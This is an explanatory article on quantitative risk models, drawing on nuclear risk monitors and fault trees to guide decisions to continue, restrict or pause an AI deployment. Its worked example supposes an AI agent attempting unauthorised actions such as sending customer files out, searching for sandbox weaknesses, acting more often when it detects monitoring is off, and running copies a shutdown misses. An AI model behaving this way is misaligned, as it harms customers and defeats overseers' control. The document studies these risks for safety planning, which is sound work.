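# Quantitative risk models for deciding whether to pause or continue an AI deployment

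## How risk models represent a system and a pause decision

A quantitative risk model breaks a technical system into parts, assigns each part a probability of failing, and computes how likely the parts are to fail in a combination that causes serious harm. Engineers developed the technique for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or, in much of the nuclear literature, probabilistic safety assessment. Many nuclear plants use such a model daily. When a pump breaks down or is out for maintenance, the staff enter the change in the model and consider the new risk level when deciding whether to keep the plant running.

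People who run AI systems can face a similar decision. If a safeguard around a system in use stops working, or turns out to be weaker than its designers believed, they have to decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime.

### Components, failures and risk

A cellar lets in groundwater whenever it rains hard. The owner has installed two electric pumps on the same circuit, either of which can keep the floor dry alone. A battery-powered water alarm hangs by the owner's bed. The pumps, the circuit and the alarm are *components*, parts whose working or failure the model tracks. The pumps and the alarm are also *safeguards*, because their purpose is to prevent or limit harm. A *failure mode* is a particular way a component can fail. A pump might not start, or it might start and burn out after an hour, and these two failure modes can differ in how often they happen and how much water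 they leave on the floor.

A risk model assigns a probability to each failure mode and a severity to each outcome, and risk includes both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, illustrates this with driving. An individual's annual chance of injury was about one in 130 and of death about one in 4,000, so "the risk of driving" means little unless it specifies both the outcome and its likelihood.

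A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that neither pump removes any water. This happens if the circuit is dead or both pumps have failed. These two causes feed an OR gate, where any one input is enough. The two pump failures feed an AND gate, which needs all of its inputs. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that analysts use AND gates to represent redundancy. From the tree, analysts extract the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. The cellar has two, one containing both pumps and the other containing only the circuit, so the circuit is a single point of failure. The owner can see from this list, without any probabilities, that a third pump on the same circuit would be a poor use of money.

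An *event tree* runs forwards from an initiating event, here the heavy rain, and follows what happens as each safeguard in turn works or fails. If the pumps work, the floor stays dry. If they fail but the alarm wakes the owner, the boiler may survive. If the alarm fails too, the cellar floods. In a full assessment, fault trees supply the probabilities at the event tree's branches.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities at the AND gate gives the right answer only if the pumps fail independently, and silt from one storm can clog both. Engineers call the failure of several components through one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Because of this possibility, the estimated chance that one pump will fail should rise if silt has just clogged the other, but not if the owner has sent the other away for its annual service. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports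 that the first version of one commercial risk tool treated every absent component as if it were out for planned maintenance, so the estimate for its twin stayed the same even after a real breakdown.

### From missiles to reactors

The reliability engineer Marvin Rausand (2005) traces the fault tree to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories used it to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

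The method's first large trial was in nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Rasmussen to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that he planned to calculate probabilities for innumerable chains of component failures and add them up. He took this approach because commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so he could not estimate a rate from past accidents. The team did have records of pumps, pipes and valves, and of mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. They combined these using event trees and fault trees and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They put the uncertainty on their accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction, and conceded that nobody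 could prove the list of accident sequences complete.

*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short web history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, describes the study's rough reception. An outside review that the agency set up in 1977 praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the executive summary passed over the uncertainty in its estimates. The Commission disavowed the summary. Then in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error led to an accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk. The accident supported the study's account of how a core might melt, which was enough to bring PRA back into regulation, although one accident could hardly confirm a figure of one in 20,000.

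### The average plant and the plant as it is today

Rasmussen's study addressed the policy question of how dangerous reactors of a certain type are in general. An operator whose cooling pump is out for repair needs to know the risk of running that particular plant without it. *Nuclear plant safety evaluation system*, a 1980s patent by Herbst, Sider and colleagues that belonged to the reactor maker Combustion Engineering, describes a machine for this situation. Plants already had technical specifications, which set the minimum equipment that must be working, but these limited the added risk only qualitatively.

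The patented system works in two stages. A large computer first reduces the whole plant model to its minimal cut sets, each made up of an initiating event and the component failures that would defeat the response to it. This list changes only when the plant's design changes. The second stage runs in the control room. When a component leaves service, the operator types in the change (or a sensor reports it), and a small computer treats that component as certain to fail and recalculates only the cut sets that contain it. The screen plots the hourly risk of core damage for the past five days, the present, and the next five days under the planned maintenance schedule. A table below the curve lists the out-of-service equipment, ranked by how much each item's return would lower the risk.

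Such a tool is now called a *risk monitor*. *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes the point-in-time risk it calculates from the average risk in an ordinary assessment. An ordinary assessment gives every component its usual chance of being out of action. A risk monitor uses the actual *configuration*, meaning which components are working, degraded or out of service right now, and returns a *risk state*, which is a figure or a coloured band for that configuration. It also accounts for weather. In the guide's example, heavy snowfall should not contribute to the risk profile in summer.

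A fixed assessment of the cellar might estimate one flood every so many years, with some allowance for the weeks when a pump is away for repair. That average is useful to an insurer, but it is a poor guide to whether the owner should carry the boxes upstairs tonight, when one pump is at the repair shop and a storm is forecast. Next week, with both pumps working and dry weather, the true risk will be well below the average.

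The "living" assessment falls between the two, and analysts update it as the design, the operation or the data change. Risk monitors developed from living assessments. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005) date the first monitors to 1988 and report more than 110 in operation by the end of 2003. Staff still make the decision, and the IAEA guide recommends that they weigh the risk figure together with the technical specifications and defence in depth, the principle of having several independent layers of protection. It also warns against using a risk monitor for any decision that the parts missing from its model might affect.

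### An AI deployment as a set of components

To apply any of this to AI, somebody first has to choose the system's boundary. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, concern themselves with the whole AI system, including its tools, its interfaces and the scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model take actions), and not with the stand-alone AI model. On that view a deployment has at least these components:

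| Component | Function | A possible failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Carries out the tasks that users or the developer set | Takes a harmful action outside its task |
| Sandbox | Confines the AI model to an isolated computing environment | Leaves a network route open |
| Activity monitor | Watches what the AI system does and raises alerts | Raises no alert on a harmful action |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the system and what it can reach | Grant an account wider permissions than it needs |
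| Response team | Investigates alerts and intervenes | Has nobody on duty when an alert arrives |
| Shutdown mechanism | Stops the system | Misses copies that run elsewhere |

The activity monitor in this table is a safeguard inside the deployment. A risk monitor would be outside the deployment and would use the activity monitor's status as one of its inputs.

An event tree for such a deployment might begin when an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software, attempts to connect to a computer outside its sandbox. The first branch is whether the sandbox blocks the connection. If it doesn't, the next branches are whether the activity monitor raises an alert, whether the response team reads it in time, and whether the shutdown mechanism stops everything that is running. These safeguards could also fail from a common cause, such as a bad settings file that opens the sandbox and switches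 off the alerts.

The AI model itself is an awkward entry in the list. Herbst and colleagues modelled their plant down to individual components partly because one failure can both start an accident and damage the equipment that should respond to it. A burst pipe, for example, can wreck a nearby pump. A capable AI model could be a more extreme case, because it may both start the accident and search for weaknesses in the sandbox meant to contain it.

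### Continue, restrict, pause, resume

The person in charge of a deployment has four broad choices. To *continue* is to leave the system running in its present configuration, perhaps while engineers repair whatever has failed. To *restrict* is to keep it running with less room to do harm, such as by limiting it to fewer users, cutting off its internet access or narrowing its tasks. To *pause* is to stop it, intending to restart it later, and to *resume* is to restart it once the reasons for the pause no longer hold. Nuclear operators have counterparts to most of these choices. *Use of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Configuration Risk Management* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for a Chinese plant, which enters a yellow zone when its risk reaches double the baseline. Staff must then finish repairs quickly and may add compensating measures. In the red zone, they must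 shut the plant down immediately.

Stopping a system also carries risks. A reactor keeps producing heat after fission stops, and Rasmussen's team counted failures to remove that heat among the ways a core could melt. Pausing an AI service deprives users of something they may rely on, and if the service was doing security work, pausing it also leaves a gap in protection. A fair comparison therefore weighs the risk and costs of running the present configuration against those of each alternative. Resuming also requires a judgement that the repaired configuration is better than the one that prompted the pause.

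The usefulness of a risk model for deciding whether to pause an AI deployment depends on whether its figures help with that choice and where its probabilities come from. A figure can help with some decisions even if nobody trusts its absolute value. For example, it might reliably show that running without the activity monitor is much worse than running without one of two access limits, which is enough to decide what to repair first. But a *risk threshold*, a level of estimated risk at which a stated action such as a pause becomes due, only works if the estimate itself is roughly right.

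Rasmussen had no record of accidents to work from, so he estimated their probabilities from existing records of part failures. Wellock writes that fault trees gave realistic odds only when there was enough data and engineers were imaginative enough to identify the important sequences, which was difficult for an accident that had never happened. An AI deployment may also lack records of part failures.

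AI researchers have named several features that strain the classical method further. PRA assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues doubt this for large language models, the text-trained systems behind current AI assistants, because people use them in open-ended settings, because their decision logic is opaque, and because they can fail in ways that mask the error. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that a modern AI model does not come apart into smaller mechanisms with known failure rates, as a power grid does, and that its behaviour is often in flux. (Wisakanto is an author of both papers, so their agreement counts for a little less than it might.)

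These objections apply more to some of the six components than to others. The opacity is inside the AI model, which a risk model could treat as a single component. Wisakanto and colleagues grant that component-based analysis can work for traditional software with well-defined modules, and much of a sandbox or a shutdown mechanism is this kind of software. But they also point out that an AI system can discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes. In that case, a safeguard's failure probability depends partly on which AI model it has to contain.

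Fast change is an especially serious problem for risk monitors. The list of cut sets in the Herbst patent stays valid until somebody redesigns the plant. Releasing a new version of an AI model, or fine-tuning it (further training that adjusts a finished model), is a redesign in this sense, and it can happen before anyone has gathered much evidence about the previous version.

Wisakanto and colleagues respond by placing each novel risk in a coarse probability band, for instance an order of magnitude wide, instead of giving it a point probability. That seems to be as much precision as the evidence supports. But it makes the result harder to use for decisions, because the doubling of risk that moves the Chinese plant into its yellow zone would often leave an AI deployment in the same band.

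## Calculating risk from the status of components

A fictional company runs an AI agent that works on customers' files. About twice a month, the agent attempts a harmful, unauthorised action, such as sending a file to an outside computer. The sandbox has a 0.01 chance of failing to block each attempt. If an attempt gets through, the activity monitor has a 0.05 chance of missing it, and the response team has a 0.1 chance of failing to stop it after an alert. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to measure most of them, but this small example shows how to calculate a risk figure from the status of each safeguard, and which inputs most affect a pause decision.

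### Adding up the cut sets

An attempt does harm if the sandbox fails and either the activity monitor or the response fails as well. So there are two minimal cut sets, each of which begins with an attempt:

- The sandbox fails and the activity monitor misses the attempt.
- The sandbox fails and the response fails.

Herbst and colleagues find the rate of each cut set by multiplying the rate of its initiating event by the failure probability of every component in it, then add the rates together. Here the missed detection contributes 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 harmful events a month and the failed response contributes 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002, for a total of 0.003. This is slightly too high because it double-counts events where the activity monitor misses the attempt and the response would have failed anyway. These occur at a rate of 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a month. Subtracting them leaves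 a baseline of 0.0029 harmful events a month, or about one every 29 years.

Analysts usually skip the exact correction for large models. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), the technical manual for NRC-sponsored software, explains that a typical model can produce millions of cut sets, while the exact method is practical for only about 50. By default, the software multiplies together the probabilities that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from one. Unlike a simple sum, the result can't exceed 1, but it is still too high when cut sets share a component. Both cut sets above contain the sandbox, so the default would also give about 0.003, an overestimate of 3%, which hardly matters given the uncertainty in the inputs.

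### Changing a component's status

If the activity monitor goes down, its failure probability becomes 1, and every attempt that escapes the sandbox does harm. The rate of harm rises to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a month, about seven times the baseline.

If the sandbox fails instead, all attempts get out, and the other two safeguards have to stop them. The chance that at least one of the two fails is 0.145 (0.05 plus 0.1, minus the overlap of 0.005). The rate of harmful events is then 2 × 0.145 = 0.29 a month, or roughly one every three and a half months, which is a hundred times the baseline.

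Setting a failed component's probability of failure to 1 in the stored cut sets, as the Herbst patent does, can overstate the risk. For the outage of the activity monitor, this gives 0.022 instead of the correct 0.02. With the monitor out, a sandbox failure is enough on its own, so the cut set that combines it with a failed response is redundant. Smith and colleagues avoid this error by letting the analyst mark the component as failed in the fault tree and then generate a new list of cut sets.

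A stored list can also understate the risk. To keep the list manageable, Herbst and colleagues drop cut sets with a very low probability. Three failures with a probability of 0.001 each have a one-in-a-billion chance of coinciding, so they would probably drop that combination. If two of the three components later break, the chance of all three being failed rises to one in a thousand, but the combination is no longer on the list. Nuclear Engineering International advises against running a risk monitor from a stored list because the list may be incomplete once the plant changes its operating mode.

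Components can also be partly broken. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts who assess plant incidents, distinguishes between complete failures, degraded components, and incipient faults that have not yet affected performance much. For a degraded component, analysts might raise the failure probability. If an update made the activity monitor miss 20% of attempts instead of 5%, the company's rate would nearly double to 0.0056 a month. An incipient fault, such as a log disk that is filling up but has not yet blocked any alerts, would not change the rate.

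### A cause that two safeguards share

So far the example has treated the failures as independent. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a bad settings file, disables both the sandbox and the activity monitor in 0.002 of attempts, and that the probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 cover only independent failures. The model gains a third minimal cut set, an attempt plus the shared cause, which contributes 2 × 0.002 = 0.004 a month. The baseline rises from 0.0029 to about 0.0069. The shared cause affects only one attempt in 500 but accounts for more than half of the risk, because it disables both safeguards at once.

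Adding the shared cause to the model hardly changes the extra risk from an outage of the activity monitor. The outage raises the rate from 0.0069 to 0.0240 with the shared cause and from 0.0029 to 0.0200 without it, an increase of 0.0171 in both cases. A bad settings file does harm whether or not the activity monitor is already down, so it adds the same amount to the rate before and during the outage and cancels out of the difference.

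A manager can estimate fairly well how much risk an outage adds without knowing much about the shared cause. Judging whether the deployment is safe enough in the first place requires the baseline risk, and overlooking the shared cause would make that figure less than half of what it should be. *Technical Basis Guide Describing How to Perform Safety Margin Configuration Risk Management* (Knudsen and Smith, 2013) recommends using the increase in risk to grade a fault that NRC inspectors have found, and the absolute level to decide whether planned maintenance should go ahead. The absolute level is harder to get right because it has to include every important route to harm.

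The cancellation only works if the outage is not evidence of the shared cause. A planned upgrade meets this condition, but an unexplained failure, like the clogged pump in the cellar, could mean that the other safeguard is affected too. In the example, the activity monitor fails in about 0.052 of attempts, and the shared cause accounts for 0.002 of attempts, or roughly 4% of the failures. If the same proportion holds for lasting faults, there is a 4% chance after an unexplained failure that the sandbox is open too. The rate is then about 0.096 a month, four times the rate for a planned outage.

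The NRC handbook warns that leaving the shared-cause probability at its usual value after a real failure will always underestimate the risk. It also forbids analysts from lowering the estimate because a test found the twin component working. That rule makes sense for grading a past lapse, where the aim is to establish what could have happened. But ignoring such a test would be a mistake when deciding whether to keep an AI agent running, because the risk of continuing is lower if engineers check the sandbox and find it closed.

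A component's measured failure probability may already include failures from shared causes, a problem Knudsen and Smith discuss for pumps. If the tests behind the sandbox's 0.01 included some bad settings files, adding another 0.002 would count those failures twice.

### How long a safeguard can stay out of service

Nuclear plants have long set deadlines for repairs. *Evaluation of Allowed Outage Times Through Risk Priority Numbers*, a conference paper from the Y-12 National Security Complex, follows an earlier handbook in defining the *allowed outage time* as how long a safety component can stay out of order before somebody has to act. One way to calculate it is to divide the total extra risk allowed by the extra risk that the outage adds per month.

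Nuclear regulators publish numerical limits on the extra risk from an outage, but the company has to choose its own. Suppose it tolerates 0.001 extra expected harmful events per outage, or one per thousand such outages. The allowed time is then 0.001 / 0.0171 = 0.058 months, or about 1.8 days, for the activity monitor and two and a half hours for the sandbox.

This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not the activity monitor is running. If it attempts harmful actions twice as often while the monitor is down, there are four attempts a month during the outage. The sandbox lets through about 1.2% of them, counting both its separate failures and the shared cause, so there are 0.048 harmful events a month. The extra risk is then 0.041 a month, and the allowed time falls to about 0.7 days. The shared cause no longer cancels out, because doubling the attempts also doubles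 the harmful events it leads to.

A reactor model can hold the rate of initiating events fixed while the status of the safeguards changes, because a pipe is no more likely to burst when the backup pump's alarm is switched off. Outside conditions do raise some rates. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of a storm, which makes a loss of outside power more likely. But the chance of a storm doesn't depend on whether the emergency generator is under repair. An AI agent, however, may detect that monitoring is off and make more attempts as a result. The company therefore couldn't estimate the attempt rate during an outage from the months when the activity monitor was working, and during the outage it would also have lost its main means of counting attempts.

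A deadline also makes sense only if stopping is safer than running. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta point out in *Risk-Based Evaluation of Allowed Outage Times (AOTs) Considering Risk of Shutdown* that shutting down a reactor whose heat-removal equipment is degraded could be substantially riskier than running it for as long as a repair usually takes. The AI company might face a milder version of this problem. Suppose each restart causes an expected 0.001 harmful events, because engineers have to reload the settings and may get one wrong. Running without the activity monitor causes an expected 0.024 a month, so a pause reduces the total risk only if the repair takes longer than about 1.25 days.

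*Risk-Informed Methodology for decision-making on Technical Specifications Allowed Outage Times* (Authén and Cederhorn, 2024) combines the calculated time with a qualitative risk analysis. That seems wise for AI too, because the result depends heavily on an attempt rate that the company can only guess.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

The calculations above start from a known fault, but engineers may not discover that a sandbox is open until they next check it. If faults arise at a steady rate and engineers check at regular intervals, a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The average *unavailability*, the fraction of time that the component is out of action, is therefore about half the fault rate multiplied by the checking interval.

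Suppose somebody misconfigures the sandbox 0.1 times a month on average. Its unavailability from this cause is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05 with monthly checks and 0.1 × (1/30) / 2 = 0.0017 with daily checks. For a standby component with fault rate λ and check interval T, Smith and colleagues give the exact formula 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT). It yields 0.048 for monthly checks, so the rule of thumb, λT / 2, is close enough.

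Adding these faults to the sandbox's existing 0.01 gives the company an average of 0.021 harmful events a month with monthly checks and 0.0074 with daily ones. Automating a daily check would be a cheap way to remove almost two-thirds of the risk, if it detects the misconfigurations that matter.

Repairs add to the exposure if the system keeps running during them. If each repair takes two days, the unavailability grows by 0.1 × (2/30) = 0.0067, four times the contribution from daily checking. Checking every hour would then achieve little, and the company would do better to speed up its repairs or pause the system during them.

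Analysts can use the same reasoning to assess a fault after it is discovered. When NRC analysts can't establish when a fault began, they usually count half the time since the component last worked, plus the repair time. If the evidence indicates that the fault dates from the last successful use, they count the whole period. Suppose the company confirmed that its activity monitor was working on 1 April and found on 1 May that it had failed. Counting half the interval, the company would assume that the deployment ran unmonitored for 15 days. At 0.0171 extra expected events a month, that adds 0.0085 expected events, over eight times the budget for an outage. If the logs show that an update on 1 April caused the fault, the figure doubles.

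### Which component matters most

Engineers use *importance measures* to rank components. *Risk achievement worth*, which Smith and colleagues call the risk increase ratio, is the risk with a component failed divided by the baseline risk. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the baseline risk that comes from cut sets containing the component. The table gives both measures for the version of the example that includes the shared cause but excludes the unnoticed misconfigurations.

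| Component or cause | Harmful events a month if it has failed | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0.29 | 43 | 0.42 |
| Activity monitor | 0.024 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| Response team | 0.024 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Shared cause | 2 | 290 | 0.58 |

The shares add up to more than 1 because most cut sets contain several components.

Losing the activity monitor raises risk as much as losing the response team, because an alert is useless without a response and the team can't respond without an alert. The two therefore have the same risk achievement worth. But the response team fails twice as often in normal operation, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is twice as high, and improving it would reduce the baseline risk more. Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding which components the company must not lose, and Fussell-Vesely importance for deciding which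 to improve.

Risk achievement worth is a ratio, so an error in the baseline distorts it. Adding the shared cause to the model lowered the activity monitor's value from 6.9 to 3.5, even though an outage adds the same 0.0171 events a month in both versions. Likewise, a rule that requires action when the risk reaches some multiple of the baseline, like the yellow zone at the Chinese plant, will trigger too early if an incomplete model makes the baseline too low.

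Risk monitors use a measure called "restoration worth", which depends on the present configuration. Nuclear Engineering International describes it as the factor by which the risk would fall if staff returned a component to service. If the company has lost both its sandbox and its activity monitor, every attempt does harm, at a rate of 2 a month. Repairing the activity monitor would cut the rate to 0.29 a month, but repairing the sandbox would cut it to 0.024, so the sandbox should come first.

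"Test worth" is the factor by which a test would reduce the risk if staff ran it now. With monthly checks, the chance that the sandbox has an unnoticed misconfiguration rises from zero just after a check to nearly 0.1 just before the next. At that point, a check that finds no fault cuts the estimated risk by a factor of about five. Using the average chance of 0.05 would not show how test worth rises between checks.

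### Uncertainty in the inputs

Every input so far has been a single number. To account for uncertainty, analysts instead give each input a probability distribution. Smith and colleagues' software draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the risk from those values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results represents the uncertainty in the risk estimate.

If we ignore the shared cause, the rate of harmful events during the activity monitor's outage is the number of attempts a month multiplied by the sandbox's failure probability. Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that the true number of attempts is within a factor of 3 of two a month, and 90% confident that the true failure probability is within a factor of 10 of 0.01. Suppose both uncertainties follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With enough draws, half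 of the results are below 0.02 harmful events a month, and 90% are between about 0.0016 and 0.26. The mean is about 0.07, over three times the median, because a small share of the draws have a very high sandbox failure probability and raise the average.

That mean depends heavily on the width of the distribution, which may be little more than a guess. If the analysts trust the sandbox figure to within a factor of 5 instead of 10, the median stays at 0.02 but the mean drops to 0.04. The mean also depends on whether the original estimates were medians or means. Smith and colleagues' software normally takes means as input. If the two attempts a month and the 0.01 were means, the mean result would remain 0.02 however wide the uncertainty.

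Estimates that come from the same data can also be wrong in the same direction, so an analyst can group them and have the software use the same draw for all of them. This would be appropriate if the company had hired one team of testers to attack both the sandbox and the activity monitor. An unskilled team would make both safeguards look better than they are, and drawing the two values separately would understate the chance that both are weak.

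### Comparing expected loss with the cost of a pause

To decide between running and pausing, the company has to estimate the cost of each. Suppose a harmful event costs $100 million and a pause costs $5 million a month in lost business. The expected monthly loss from running is the monthly rate of harmful events multiplied by the loss per event, which equals the cost of pausing when the rate is 5 / 100 = 0.05 a month. The company should pause if the rate is above this break-even point and continue if it is below.

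The rule also applies to restricting the deployment. Suppose barring the agent from sensitive files costs the company $1 million a month and limits the loss from an event to $20 million. The table shows the total monthly cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Configuration | Harmful events a month | Continue | Restrict | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 0.0069 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5 |
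| Activity monitor down for maintenance | 0.024 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Activity monitor failed, cause unknown | 0.096 | 9.6 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Sandbox failed | 0.29 | 29 | 6.9 | 5 |

The company should continue the deployment during normal operation, restrict the agent whenever the activity monitor is down, and pause if the sandbox fails. If it cannot restrict the agent, it should keep the agent running during planned maintenance of the monitor but pause after an unexplained failure. If the agent attempts harmful actions twice as often while unwatched, even planned maintenance has a rate of 0.048, just below the break-even point.

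This rule is more lenient than the earlier budget for outages, which required action after 1.8 days. Losing the activity monitor adds about $57,000 a day in expected losses, while a pause costs about $167,000 a day, so on costs alone the company would never pause for a planned outage. A stricter limit could be reasonable if most of the harm falls on people outside the company, because the company might otherwise undercount their losses.

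The size of the loss matters as much as the rate. If a harmful event cost $10 billion, the break-even rate would be 0.0005 a month, far below the baseline. The company should then pause even with every safeguard working, regardless of how much an outage is estimated to add. For severe harms, the decision therefore depends on the absolute baseline, which is the figure most vulnerable to error from shared causes and missing failure modes.

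In *Prototypic Enhanced Risk Monitor Framework and Evaluation*, Ramuhalli, Coble and colleagues (2015) applied similar reasoning to reactors, linking a risk monitor to an economic model to estimate the financial risk of actions such as deferring maintenance. They found that the uncertainty bounds on the monitor's output can affect how well operators make such trade-offs, and called for better estimates of where the uncertainty comes from.

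The AI company has the same problem. In the simulation above, the interval from 0.0016 to 0.26 includes the break-even rate of 0.05. The median of 0.02 favours continuing, while the mean of 0.07 favours pausing. A company that only wants to minimise its expected loss should use the mean, but slightly more confidence in the sandbox lowers the mean to 0.04 and changes the decision to continuing. The estimate can't settle the decision because the result depends on how the analysts chose to express their uncertainty.

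More testing may then be worth paying for. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.08 a month. The mean is 0.045, so without further information the company should continue, at an expected loss of $4.5 million a month. If a test could reveal the true rate, the company would continue at 0.01 and lose an expected $1 million, or pause at 0.08 and lose $5 million. The average is $3 million, so the test is worth up to $1.5 million for each month the decision covers. An imperfect test would be worth less. If the two possible rates were instead 0.01 and 0.04, the company should continue at either rate, so it would have no reason to pay for a test, at least for this decision.

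### When failures depend on time and on each other

A standard fault tree records which components fail but not when. Knudsen and Smith show how this can distort a risk estimate, using an example of two pumps where the second starts only if the first breaks. Each fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, and the plant needs cooling for 24 hours. The fault tree treats both pumps as though they had to run for the full 24 hours, and gives a probability of (1 − e^(−0.24))² = 0.046 that both fail. But if the first pump breaks after ten hours, the second has to run for only fourteen. The exact probability is 1 − 1.24 × e^(−0.24) = 0.025, so the fault tree's estimate is nearly twice as high as it should be.

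The same report simulates a loss of the plant's normal feedwater, but this result is much weaker. In the simulation, a pump outage added 0.008 core damage events a year, about half of the 0.015 from the fault tree. But each run covered only 100 years, with nine feedwater losses in the normal case and eleven in the outage case. About 40% of the losses in each run ended in core damage, so the whole increase comes from the two additional losses, which look like chance rather than an effect of the pump outage.

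Timing could matter a good deal for an AI deployment because the response team has to act before a transfer finishes. Knudsen and Smith describe a method for estimating human error that multiplies the usual error probability by 10 if people barely have enough time and by 0.1 if they have extra time. For the AI company's response team, this would change the 0.1 chance of failure to near certainty for late alerts and 0.01 for early ones. If half the alerts came late and half came early, the average would be about 0.5. A *dynamic model* simulates the course of each event, so it can use the right value each time, but it requires estimates of how quickly alerts arrive and how long transfers take.

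Ramuhalli and colleagues let failure probabilities change over time. In their model of a simplified liquid-metal-cooled reactor, components become more likely to fail as they age and return to their original condition after a repair. The overall risk can keep rising after a repair because the other components are still aging. Their proposed monitor would estimate each component's failure probability from its measured condition, which requires sensors and a model of how that component wears out. Software doesn't wear out this way, but an activity monitor could lose accuracy as users find new ways to use the agent.

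A *Bayesian network* replaces the fault tree's strict AND and OR gates with tables that give the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. It can therefore represent an agent whose behaviour depends on whether anyone is watching, and researchers have begun to build such networks for AI risks. But the tables grow quickly as causes are added. If the attempt rate depends only on whether the activity monitor is running, the network needs two rates where the fault tree used one. If it also depends on whether the agent has internet access and which of two model versions is in use, the network needs eight, and the company would have to find evidence for each.

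## Operating records from nuclear plants

Staff at US nuclear plants run calculations like these every week, because federal regulations require them to assess the risk before taking equipment out of service. The industry has tried, with mixed success, to find out whether this routine makes plants safer and to collect failure rates for equipment that runs on software.

### The duty to assess risk before maintenance

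The NRC published its Maintenance Rule in July 1991 because it had concluded that proper maintenance is essential to plant safety, according to its *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1995). In July 1999 the agency added a paragraph requiring operators to "assess and manage the increase in risk" from maintenance before they begin it. The requirement covers tests as well as repairs, since a pump being tested may be unable to respond to an accident.

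The NRC endorses the industry's own guideline for complying, NUMARC 93-01. (The limits below come from Revision 4D. The NRC's *Regulations and Guidance* page lists the later Revision 4F as the endorsed version.) Under this guideline, taking a single component out of service needs little extra analysis. The technical specifications already limit how long it can be out, so staff only have to consider unusual conditions such as an approaching storm. When several components will be out together, staff have to assess the combination by using a risk model, reasoning about the remaining safeguards, or both.

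Plants have to assess risk but don't have to own a risk monitor. Moreno, Tirsun and Trull (2019) report in *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* that most have adopted software for these assessments anyway.

### Risk limits and colour bands

Nuclear risk monitors calculate two main measures. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per year that melt a significant amount of a reactor's fuel. *Large early release frequency* counts only the accidents that also release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have time to leave. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, NEI, gives a core damage frequency of about one core melt per 69,000 years for a common type of Westinghouse reactor.

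Taking a component out of service raises both frequencies. Multiplying the increase by the length of the outage gives the added probability of an accident, and NUMARC 93-01 ties the operator's duties to that probability:

| Added probability of core damage | Added probability of a large early release | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Follow normal work controls |
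| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Consider factors that the model can't quantify, and take measures to control the risk |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Not normally enter the configuration voluntarily |

There is also a limit on the core damage frequency itself. Operators should think carefully before entering a configuration that would raise it above 1 in 1,000 a year, and should then stay only for a very short time and with a clear understanding of what is causing the risk. At that frequency, an outage adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the probability of core damage in about nine hours, and 1 in 100,000 in under four days.

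These numbers are one acceptable way to comply, and each plant sets its own thresholds. They apply mainly to planned work. If a pump breaks down and pushes the plant over a limit, the guideline doesn't require a shutdown. Staff must reassess the risk on a reasonable schedule, without delaying the repair. An AI company that wanted a rule for pausing after an unexpected failure therefore couldn't simply copy these limits.

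Plants usually convert the figures into colours. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives two typical sets of thresholds:

| Colour | Present risk as a multiple of the baseline | Added probability of core damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 2 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Normal work controls |
| Yellow | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Some measures to control the risk |
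| Orange | 10 | 1 in 200,000 | More such measures |
| Red | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | Never enter voluntarily; reduce the risk or shut down |

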